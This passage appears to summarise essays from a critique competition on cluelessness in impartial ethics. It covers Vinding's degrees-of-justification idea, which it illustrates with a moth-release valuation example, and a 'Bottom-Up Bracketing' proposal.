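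Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, announce the winners of a competition for critiques of the argument. The competition attracted 76 essays, and Thornley won first prize for a challenge based on adding further actions and mixtures of actions. The judges, who included DiGiovanni, saw some promise in the winning approaches, but Aldred and Tremlett report that their minds had not changed significantly.

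In *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, Magnus Vinding questions the requirement that an option win under every reasonable valuation. He suggests that an agent could have more or less justification for preferring an option. This would help if releasing the moth won on nearly all the reasonable values of x. But we would need a way to count those values, and the choice of method can affect the result. Releasing the moth wins when x is above −36. That is about a third of the range from −100 to −5 if we count evenly, but about two thirds if we count by ratio, so that going from −5 to −10 covers as much of the range as going from −50 to −100.

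The other second-place essay, *Bottom-Up Bracketing*, still requires impartiality but compares what each action would do for one person at a time. If it is indeterminate which action would be better for someone, that comparison provides no reason for either action, and the agent decides based on the people for whom there is an answer. As a result, the agent cannot always follow the principle that an option is better if it would turn out better in every state.
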